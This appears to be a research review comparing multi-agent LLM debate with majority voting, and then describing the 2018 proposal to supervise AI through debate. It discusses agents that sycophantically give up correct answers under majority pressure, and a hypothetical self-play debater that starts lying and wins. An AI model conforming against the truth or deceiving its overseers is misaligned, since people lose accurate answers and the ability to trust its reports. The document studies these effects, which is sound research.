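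These results differ from the poor record of self-correction elsewhere. Reflection did worse than a single agent on two of Du and colleagues' tasks, and Wunderlich and colleagues found that a model that repeatedly refined its own answer scored below chain of thought. But those experiments had one agent revising, while Bertalanič and Fortuna took a vote among ten. Bertalanič and Fortuna's prompts also limited the first answer to four lines, which probably left the models too little room to work and made a second attempt unusually valuable. A single agent allowed to write ten times as much did about as well as the debate or better, and with Qwen on the hard MMLU questions it scored six points higher.

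Both teams revised their answers, so the experiment does not test debate against plain self-consistency. The agents in the debate saw only a shortened version of each other's reasoning.

### Token limits can decide the winner

With debate, Ministral scored 20.7% on GSM-Hard, below its score for a single answer, which would mean debate hurt accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of this to a 350-token limit on each reply. Agents that had read nine other answers tended to write longer replies and run out of tokens before giving a final answer. On the hard MMLU questions, the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's answers unusable. When they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens on those questions, debate ended up only 3.3 points behind.

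A similar problem affected the test with 23 models. Some of the models wrote tens of thousands of tokens before each answer. By the last round of a debate, the transcript filled their context window (the most text a model can process at once), so they returned nothing, and the scoring program marked the empty replies wrong. Debate initially trailed the vote by 1.8 points. After the experimenters reran the affected cases with a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points.

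On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, a different limit favoured debate. Eight models had been running with 4,096 tokens for their reasoning instead of the intended 40,960. Many of the independent answers broke off before reaching a conclusion, while agents late in a debate could build on what others had written. Debate led the vote by four points in a trial with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23. With the intended limit, the vote was 0.6 points ahead, which is no real difference.

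*Think More or Read More?* gives a mathematical account of this trade-off for agents that have to read and reason within one window. Suppose the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each of the other agents' messages takes m, and a fixed overhead takes c. An agent in a group of n then has this much room to reason:

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

Suppose the context window is 1,500 tokens, the question takes 100, overhead takes 50, and each agent reads a 300-token message from every other agent. Each agent then has 750 tokens left in a group of three, but only 150 in a group of five. An independent voter reads no messages, so it has 1,350 tokens left however many voters there are.

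Having fewer tokens for a solution reduces accuracy more on some problems than on others. A single model's measured accuracy is near zero until it has enough tokens for a solution, then climbs steeply and levels off. Three agents therefore lose little by reading each other if 750 tokens are plenty, but the accuracy of a group of five drops sharply if a solution needs 400.

More agents also help less than their number suggests, because copies of one model make similar mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' results, n agents are worth only

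n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, nine agents count as three, and no number of agents can count as more than four. This limit applies to votes as well as debates. The best size for a debate is where the gain from another vote no longer makes up for the lost room. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and one window size on GSM8K, the formula puts it at about five agents, while a group of eight has too little room left to reason.

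Across five models, four tasks and 980 combinations of window and group size, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of cases. Debate was ahead by more than chance would explain in only about five cases (0.5%). The gap was widest in small windows and nearly disappeared in a large one, so the 93% depends on how small the windows were.

### More rounds

Further rounds add little after the agents have read each other's answers once. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also reports a test of ten teams, each with three different models, over one to five rounds. Average accuracy on four tasks was 84.6% when the teams voted on their first answers and 87.2% after one exchange. With more rounds, it stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 81.0% after two rounds to 78.6% after five. GSM8K was the only task on which accuracy rose with every round, and the last three rounds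 together added 1.3 points there.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rounds from two to four and the number of agents from three to nine. Scores mostly stayed flat or fell. Only Exchange-of-Thought on GSM8K kept improving as they added agents, and it eventually passed chain of thought. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, the best debates always had two rounds.

### Mixing models

Defenders of debate have a good reply to many of these results: copies of one model can offer each other little new information. Zhang and colleagues share this view, despite their negative findings. They changed the debate methods to pick GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent had to answer. With this change, Du and colleagues' method averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when all agents were GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when all were Llama. It also beat chain of thought,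 which averaged 72.5% across the two models.

That last comparison favors the mixed team because the 72.5% includes the weaker model. GPT-4o-mini's nine chain-of-thought scores average 77.0%, slightly above the mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, GPT-4o-mini with self-consistency averages 80.4% and the mixed debate averages 80.0%, so a vote among the better model's own answers would have done about as well. Mixing models clearly improved debate, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare mixed debate with a vote among the same two models.

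*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compares debate with voting at equal cost. Each of 80 teams of three different models debated for three rounds. The control was a vote among nine answers, three generated independently by each model. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy and voting 89.4%. Debate scored higher in only 83 of 320 combinations of team and task, and its deficit was almost the same on a second set of problems.

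Teams of different models are still worth having because the different models supply the correct answers, but voting finds those answers at least as well as debate does. On knowledge questions, some teams of weaker models beat their best member by more than ten points, and in those cases voting gained 16.4 points while debate gained 13.5. Mixed teams are also better at debating. They overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model.

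A few results favor debate. Teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher when they debated than when they voted. In a separate test of five-agent teams built from four models, debate and voting were level overall, but debate scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU when two of the agents used the weakest model. That was debate's only clear win in 20 comparisons across team types and tasks, so it could easily be luck.

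Giving copies of one model different personalities works less well than mixing models. Du and colleagues gained three points on MMLU by assigning professions to the agents, but in the test with 23 models, teams with assigned characters averaged 81.9% on four tasks, compared with 84.4% for plain debate. Some of the characters were deliberately strange, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, but teams with three nearly identical characters did even worse. The loss was smaller for stronger models, so assigning characters may mainly hurt small ones.

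### Debating only when the votes disagree

Another reply is that debate should be reserved for questions that need it. Eo and colleagues proposed starting a debate only when the model has low confidence in its answer. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested how well a program could choose which questions to debate.

The experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages, and 150 GSM8K problems. Each method had a limit of 960 output tokens per question. The methods were a single greedy answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate in which two agents each spoke three times and a moderator gave the verdict.

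| Model and test | Greedy answer, % | Vote of three, % | Debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate won one of the four rows, but it used far more text to do so. A typical Llama debate on MuSiQue ran to 518 written tokens, compared with 26 for the three votes together. Debate's poor GSM8K score with Llama may be partly due to the test's token limits, which allowed each agent only 192 tokens for its first attempt but each voter 320.

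The methods often succeed on different questions, which the averages don't show. With Llama on MuSiQue, debate got 47 questions right that the vote got wrong, and the vote got 37 right that debate got wrong. Always picking a method with the right answer, when there was one, would have scored 57.7%, 14 points more than debate alone.

Disagreement among the votes was a useful but limited signal of when debate would help. All three votes differed on 74 questions, and debate raised accuracy on these from 16% to 35%, correcting 16 answers and spoiling two. When all three votes agreed, debate corrected 17 answers and spoiled 18. Hu and colleagues therefore tried voting first and debating only when all three answers differed.

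With Llama, the rule scored 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for debating every question, and triggered a debate on only a quarter of them. Hu and colleagues estimate that it costs about half as much as debating everything. With Ministral, it scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for the vote alone. These gains of 1.3 and 1.7 points could both be chance. The rule also misses most of the questions where debate would help. With Llama, 31 of the 47 answers that debate corrected were on questions where at least two votes agreed, including 17 where all three did. (The abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but the paper's table contradicts this.) A program that uses only the votes can't distinguish these questions from those where the majority is right.

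### A larger model and harder questions

Wunderlich and colleagues make the strongest case that interaction is worth the computation it requires. They object that Huang and colleagues tested only one size of debate on easy problems, and argue that a fair comparison should let each method use its best settings. They ran 34 configurations on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model than most of those in the tests above. They estimated each method's computing time, including the time to move the model's weights from memory, instead of counting tokens.

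The comparison also included mixture-of-agents, a relative of multi-agent debate. Several instances of a model answer a question, and each instance in the next layer reads all the answers and writes a new one. After a few such layers, a single instance writes the final answer. Unlike the agents in a debate, the instances see only the answers from the previous layer, so the text they read doesn't grow with every step.

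With a budget of up to about 20 times that of one chain of thought, the best results were as follows.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one answer | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 instances, 4 layers | 71.4 |

Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten answers and debate at four agents, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. The comparison shows that letting a model read other answers can improve accuracy after adding more votes has stopped helping.

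Debate beats the vote by 1.3 points, or 13 questions out of 1,000. The standard error of a score near 70% on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Picking the best configuration also favours debate, because it has two settings to vary (agents and rounds) while self-consistency has one. Mixture-of-agents has a more convincing lead of 2.7 points, but it is a different procedure from debate.

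Wunderlich and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often a single chain of thought answered them correctly. With 15 to 20 times the computing time, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones, from 8.4% to 17.4%. These figures average over all the methods, including self-consistency, so they show that extra computation helps more on hard questions but not whether debate or voting makes better use of it.

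In other tests on MMLU-Pro, voting beat debate, by 2.0 points across the 23 mostly small models and by 3.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini. *Think More or Read More?* attributes the difference from its own results to context, because Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context window. Model size could also matter, since the teams that gained slightly from debate in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* were made up of strong models.

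### Which tasks favour a vote

For questions with one short answer that a program can compare, voting is the better default. It is usually as accurate as debate, takes less compute, and allows all the answers to be generated in parallel. The case is clearest for multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. On both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, voting beat debate when the model was GPT-4o-mini, and beat or tied it when the models were smaller. If several different models are available, the evidence favours taking votes from all of them.

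Debate and voting score closer together on mathematics, and on GSM8K they are about level in most tests. On the competition problems in MATH, two debate methods scored 75.4% and 75.9% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 74.0% for voting, but the gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs. Debate may work better on questions that combine several facts, but on MuSiQue it outperformed voting with only one of two models.

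Self-consistency works by counting matching answers, which programming tasks don't provide, so the natural comparison there is with chain of thought, and most debate methods scored lower than it did. AgentVerse scored higher on HumanEval, 85.6% against 78.1%, because it ran the code and showed the agents the results. A single agent could also test its code this way.

Long texts are the hardest case to judge. On biographies, the control in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* scored 64.6% and debate scored 55.6%, but the control involved no voting. The control's score was the percentage of checkable claims that were correct, pooled across nine separate biographies. Pooling can raise that percentage without producing a better biography, and it leaves a reader who wanted one text with nine. For tasks like this, a fair alternative to debate would need some way to choose or combine whole texts.

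All of these tests used small or older models. Debate could do little to improve the strongest 2026 models' scores on GSM8K or MMLU, so the results can't show whether it would help those models on problems they still get wrong.

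## What happens to agents' answers when they read each other

If a vote is about as accurate as a debate that uses the same amount of compute, the exchange between agents can't be adding much accuracy. An agent that reads other answers sometimes gives up a wrong answer and sometimes a right one, so the discussion helps only if agents give up wrong answers more often.

### Belief as a bag of balls

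Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model these changes mathematically in *Debate or Vote*. They define an agent's "belief" in an answer as the probability that the agent will give that answer, so they make no claim about what goes on inside a language model.

Each agent can be modelled as a bag of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. If the bag holds 3 green balls for the right answer and 2 red ones for a wrong answer, the agent is right with probability 0.6. In the next round, the agent reads the group's answers, adds a ball of the matching colour for each, and draws again. Choi and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities) instead of a bag, which gives each answer the same probability. They note the close relation to Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability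 theory.

Suppose the bag holds A balls, of which a are green, so the belief in the right answer is p = a / A. The agent then reads n answers, including its own, and c of them are right. Its new belief is

p′ = (a + c) / (A + n)

If all the agents are copies of one model and each reads every answer, they all have the same belief p, so on average np of the n answers are right. Since a = Ap, the expected new belief is

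(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

An agent's expected belief after reading the other agents' answers is the same as its belief before. A sequence of random quantities with this property is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which changes with each bet but on average stays the same.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Copies that all read each other meet this condition in every round, because they start with identical bags and add identical balls. The condition can fail when agents read only their neighbours. For example, if three copies in a row each start with one green and one red ball, and only the first answers correctly, their beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent reads all three, and their average belief is about 0.38, slightly below its own 0.40, so its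 expected belief falls a little in the next round. For a group of different models, Choi and colleagues show only that the group's pooled belief is a martingale if every agent reads every other and all the bags are the same size.

### Corrected and misled in equal numbers

Suppose five copies of a model answer 200 questions, and each starts every question with 3 green balls and 2 red ones. They give 1,000 answers, of which about 600 are right. Each agent then reads all five answers to a question and answers again. On average, the model predicts these changes:

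| First answer | Right after reading | Wrong after reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 384 | 216 | 600 |
| Wrong | 216 | 184 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The discussion corrects 216 wrong answers and makes 216 right answers wrong. An agent with a wrong answer is more likely to switch to a right one than the reverse (54% against 36%), because most of the answers it reads are right. But more agents start with a right answer, so overall accuracy doesn't change.

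Agents' beliefs move much more on individual questions than they do on average. If four of the five first answers are right, every agent's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. The balls stay in the bag, so early luck carries over into later rounds. This can make a vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote among the first answers is right on about 68.3% of questions, and a vote after one exchange on about 66.7%, because the agents now share the same good or bad luck.

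All of this follows from the assumption that agents only count answers, so a careful proof and a careless guess each add one ball to the bag. People who expect debate to work think that sound reasoning persuades more readily than unsound reasoning, and the model leaves this out. The theorem therefore shows that discussion among copies has no average effect unless something gives right answers more influence than wrong ones. Whether this happens with real agents is a question for experiments.

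### The measured averages

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. The "one answer" column shows its accuracy without discussion, averaged over five runs. The other two columns show the debating agents' average accuracy after one exchange and after five, calculated before any vote.

| Task | One answer, % | After 1 exchange, % | After 5 exchanges, % |
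|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the reply people preferred) | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

Choi and colleagues describe the averages over the five exchanges as essentially flat, as a martingale's would be, which is fair for medicine, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. But on formal logic the average fell by nine points between the first exchange and the fifth, and on arithmetic it had already fallen by 27 points by the end of the first. A martingale shouldn't produce losses that large. Some of the arithmetic loss may come from the 512-token limit on replies or from answers in the wrong format, since those agents had more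 to read and discuss. Whatever the cause, the results fit the claim that discussion doesn't help on average better than the claim that it is neutral.

In a more direct check on formal logic questions, Choi and colleagues ran each of three rounds five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before the round. The difference was at most 2.3 points for both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent read only some of the other agents' answers, so the theorem's condition did not strictly hold, but the averages still stayed close to a martingale.

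### Giving right answers more weight

Discussion helps on average only if agents with wrong answers change them more readily than the theorem assumes, or agents with right answers change them less readily. Choi and colleagues first tested an extreme version, in which an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen, accuracy after two rounds was far higher than with plain debate or a vote, and on formal logic it rose from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds. This method can't be used in practice because the program has to know the answers, but it sets an upper limit on what better updating could achieve.

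They then replaced the known answer with the majority answer. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent copies the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers again. After two rounds, both versions averaged 76.3% across the seven tasks, compared with 73.3% for plain debate. A vote with no debate averaged 76.9%. So the practical fixes improved on plain debate by making it behave more like a vote.

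Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to give right answers more weight without referring to the majority. Their agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, and their mathematical model gives more weight to answers with higher confidence. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round (a submartingale). Language models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence other agents state.

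They also started debates with more varied answers by sampling ten and picking the five that differed most. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. Choosing varied answers doesn't make agents any better at recognizing the right one. The proof that it helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed, which is much of what the proof is meant to show.

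Both changes together beat a majority vote on all eight test sets with both models, by margins from 0.2 points on MMLU to 7.1 on formal logic. Plain debate scored lower than the vote on most of them. However, the comparison includes only one vote, apparently among untrained agents, so some of the gain may come from the training and would also appear in a vote among the trained models.

### Giving way to the group

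A counting agent treats a right and a wrong answer alike. Some real agents do worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using a prompt based on Du and colleagues'. Each group voted on its first answers and again after two rounds of discussion. They tested ten combinations of models on 100 questions per task, with five repetitions. These are six of the ten, with accuracy before and after discussion in per cent:

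| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

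On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell after discussion in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU it fell in seven groups, and on GSM8K in four. Several of the small changes could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten CommonsenseQA groups. Accuracy fell in the fewest groups on GSM8K, which tests school maths, perhaps because an agent can check another agent's arithmetic line by line but has no way to check a claim about what people usually do.

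More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found the reverse in its test with 23 open models, with nearly twice as many corrections as new errors, so the direction depends on the models and the questions.

Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was more likely to give up a right answer when fewer other agents agreed with it. They see this as a sign of social influence, but it could also be a sensible response, since an agent alone against two others has some reason to suspect its own answer. The agents in Choi and colleagues' model do the same thing without having any social instincts.

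Wynn and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy (a model's tendency to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs over correct ones) extends to other agents. They told the agents to maximize a payoff they would receive for each correct answer, an idea from studies in which small payments made people less partisan when answering factual questions. The prompt did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases it increased that number. This is weak evidence against sycophancy as an explanation, because a language model gets nothing from a payoff that exists only in its prompt.

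An agent may change its answer because the program asked again, because it saw what others answered, or because it read a good argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses finer controls to separate these cases. It shows some agents only their peers' answers and others the reasoning as well. According to Qian's description of the design, it also has agents reconsider alone.

### Why copies settle on the majority view

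Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), offer a different explanation of why agents are drawn to the majority's answer. They assume that a language model answers a question by working out which underlying idea, or "concept", the text expresses, and that each reply in the prompt changes the odds. If a reply is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone with concept Y in mind as from someone with concept X in mind, reading it multiplies the odds in favour of Y by 1.5. Six such replies multiply the odds by about 11, which is enough to make Y more likely even if the question alone favoured X by ten to one.

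Three of Estornell and Liu's theorems follow from this. As the number of copies of one model grows, the chance that another round changes the idea to which they give the highest probability goes to zero. As the number of similar replies grows, they outweigh both the other replies and the question itself, which Estornell and Liu call a tyranny of the majority. Expected accuracy falls as the number of agents that share a misconception rises.

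The multiplication treats each reply as independent evidence. That would be reasonable if the replies came from people who had worked on the problem separately, but copies of one model make many of the same mistakes.

To test the prediction, Estornell and Liu wrote a round of eleven replies in advance, some supporting a randomly chosen answer and the rest supporting a different one. They then measured how often a model gave the chosen answer after reading the replies. GPT-3.5, two Llama models and Mistral 7B gave it more often when more replies supported it. Because the answer was chosen at random, the models were following the number of supporting replies, not correctness. The effect was weaker when the models read only the five most diverse of the eleven replies.

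Real agents move towards agreement more strongly than the bag of balls suggests. In that model, agents who share a belief of 0.6 keep giving different answers, but real agents soon stop disagreeing. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removes almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision is unanimous. Checking the answers with a substituted ballot corrected mistakes before the debate but none afterwards. Hu and colleagues' program avoids this problem by measuring disagreement before the agents talk.

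### Arguing without moving

Unlike these studies, Qian measured whether agents that say they agree or disagree also change their own answers. The experiments used 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. These questions have no correct answer, so Qian could measure whether agents changed their answers but not whether the answers improved.

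Agents in groups of two or three first answered alone, then replied to one another's arguments for four or five turns. With every reply, an agent reported how far it agreed with the argument and which option it now chose. Agents were told on friendly turns to seek common ground and concede good points, and on hostile turns to stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone. The groups consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three models from the GPT-5.6 family, or GPT-5.6 Terra with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

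| Group | Strong agreement, friendly, % | Strong agreement, hostile, % | Final option same as first, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, same model | 92.3 | 16.7 | 94.6 |
| Two agents, same family | 81.0 | 19.3 | 92.2 |
| Two agents, mixed | 70.7 | 9.7 | 94.5 |
| Three agents, same model | 96.3 | 14.0 | 95.8 |
| Three agents, same family | 83.6 | 15.2 | 96.3 |
| Three agents, mixed | 70.7 | 9.5 | 96.6 |

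One sentence in the prompt reduced strong agreement from 71–96% of replies to 10–19%. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the agents' own labels mostly confirmed those labels, so the agents' reports generally matched what they wrote. Yet in every group, the agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons.

Some of that stability is unsurprising. Without any instruction about tone, agents reported strong agreement with 65–92% of the arguments they answered, and an agent whose partner shares its view has no reason to switch. Hostile replies can also make agents seem to disagree more than they do. In one exchange about university education, both agents completely disagreed with the survey statement from the start. Under hostile instructions, they argued over whether university suits everyone and whether it is a fundamental right, but neither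 changed its answer.

Qian therefore secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's central conclusion. The agents that received this opposition reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of their replies, up from 25.7%. But they changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention.

For the two open models, Qian could also read the probability that the model gave to each option. Before Qwen had stated an answer, it gave 45.9% on average to the option it went on to choose. Once its own answer was in the prompt, that rose to 93.0%, and later arguments barely changed it. Objections did weaken its support for its earlier reasons, and it typically went from completely agreeing with its previous statement to mostly agreeing. Inkling hardly changed on either measure.

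When an agent reported strong agreement with another agent's objection, it switched options in all 35 cases within the GPT-5.6 family and in 11 of 20 cases in mixed groups. Such agreement was rare, so only 4–5% of turns ended in a switch.

### Yielding and stubborn agents

Qian's agents tended to keep their positions, while Wynn and colleagues' agents tended to change theirs. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways, including the type of question. On a maths problem, an agent can find its own mistake after reading another solution, or copy a mistake that looks convincing. On an opinion question there is no mistake to find, and a model can accept an objection and still keep its view.

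This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports groups drifting towards shared biases when recommending investments and judging other models' output, tasks where the right answer is often unclear. The paper borrows a model from physics in which agents' views line up suddenly once their tendency to conform passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness in their answers, so a group that looks stable at one temperature setting could behave differently at another.

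The models also differ. Estornell and Liu used models from 2022 to 2024, and Wynn and colleagues' strongest was GPT-4o-mini, while Qian's 2026 models all reasoned before each reply. In Wynn and colleagues' results, the accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on every task, while weaker models lost much more. This fits the idea that stronger models are better at resisting bad arguments, but they may only face fewer of them, since their partners make fewer mistakes.

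The experiments also differ in how much pressure they put on each agent. Estornell and Liu showed a model up to eleven replies for the same answer. Qian's agents faced one argument at a time, from one or two partners, and the prompt never told them to produce an updated solution. The prompts used by Wynn and colleagues and by Du and colleagues did. No experiment has changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so it isn't clear which matters most. A good start would be to run the 2026 models with Wynn and colleagues' prompt on questions with known answers.

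The two sets of results are also closer than they look, because most answers stayed the same in both. In the test with 23 models, debate changed 11.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and Qian's agents ended with a different option in 3–8% of comparisons. The accuracy losses that Wynn and colleagues found come from the minority of answers that changed, and a few points of accuracy are enough to decide whether debate beats a vote.

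### What "debating" amounts to

"Debating" in these systems mostly means answering the question again with other answers in the prompt. The new answer depends on how many of the earlier ones agree, what the agent has already said, and how the prompt asks for a revision. How much the agents argue depends largely on the instructions and is little help in predicting whether any of them will change an answer. An agent can spot an error and correct it, as one did in Du and colleagues' treasure-chest problem. But in most of these tests, debate doesn't beat a vote among the same models, because agents make too few corrections or change nearly as many correct answers to wrong ones.

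In one of the concessions Qian reports, an agent switched its option after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent's own reasoning had left out. This suggests that the exchange is more useful when agents have something new to tell each other. Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools for this purpose, but leaves testing this to future work.

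## The 2018 proposal to supervise AI by debate

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI, a debater wins by exposing the other debater's mistakes, whereas an agent in a multi-agent debate gains nothing by exposing another agent's. The proposal starts from the limits of human feedback. A person who can do a task can train a system by demonstrating it. A person who can't do the task but can recognize a good result, such as a robot's backflip, can rate the system's attempts instead. Neither method works when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may not be able to tell whether the criticism is right, so the criticism needs a critic too. Irving and colleagues see debate as the natural limit of this series of critics.

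### The game

The simplest version has two debaters and a human judge, and it goes as follows.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

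The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In step 2 the debaters choose their answers freely and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage over courtrooms and debating contests, because no debater is assigned to defend a falsehood. Most later experiments, however, assign sides to test whether the judge can catch a debater who is wrong.

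The proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues don't claim to have proved it, and say that it has to be tested in each setting.

Their best intuition for debate comes from a game they played informally on a prototype website. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob is pretending the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the first one, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals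 it.

### Alaska or Bali

The main natural-language example is a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind and resigns. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

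Suppose Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Bob should then win, even if Hawaii is the best of the three destinations. Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and Alice has abandoned the answer she was defending. If she thought Hawaii was better, she should have opened with it. Irving and colleagues accept that this rule would be strange in a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other. But they are describing debaters at the end of training, who already open with their best answer.

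The rule also keeps debates short, because a debater who could change answers whenever it was losing would keep starting new lines of argument. A full discussion would cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and every reply to every point, forming a huge tree of arguments. A debate follows one branch of that tree. If both debaters are strong, that branch should be the one that matters most, so its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

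### Debate as a way to train

In training, two copies of one model can debate each other, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Programs had recently reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through this kind of self-play, in which a player's opponent improves as the player does. Because human judges are slow, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

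Once deployed, the trained model can skip the debate, because arguing with itself should have taught it not to give answers that an opponent could refute. Irving and colleagues mention that the models could also simulate debates at this stage to strengthen their answers, but they don't develop the idea or test it in their experiment.

Once both copies in self-play are honest, they might forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any. A copy that then starts lying would win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules out such cycles.

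### Why a weak judge might be enough

A beginner at Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play the game out, check that they follow the rules, and count the score at the end. Irving and colleagues want the judge of a debate to be in the same position, and they use the example of counting prime numbers to show how.

For example, there are 168 primes up to 1,000, but Alice claims 169. She has to split her total, and says that 95 lie between 1 and 500 and 74 between 501 and 1,000. The judge can check that 95 and 74 make 169, but can't check either count. Bob knows that the second should be 73 and points to it. Alice has to split that count too, so one of the new counts is also wrong, and Bob points to the wrong one. After about ten splits, she has to claim that a single number, such as 871, is prime. The judge divides it by 13, gets 67, and Bob wins.

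The judge did some addition and checked one number. A range up to a trillion would take only about 40 splits. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

The general theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the question), a fast but simple judge can get the right answer from a debate of moderate length if both debaters play perfectly. With only one debater, such a judge could only handle questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues warn that these arguments "are analogies only". The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob in the example could count the primes in every half himself.

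### The test on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers trained it on randomly chosen pixels, and it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six such pixels.

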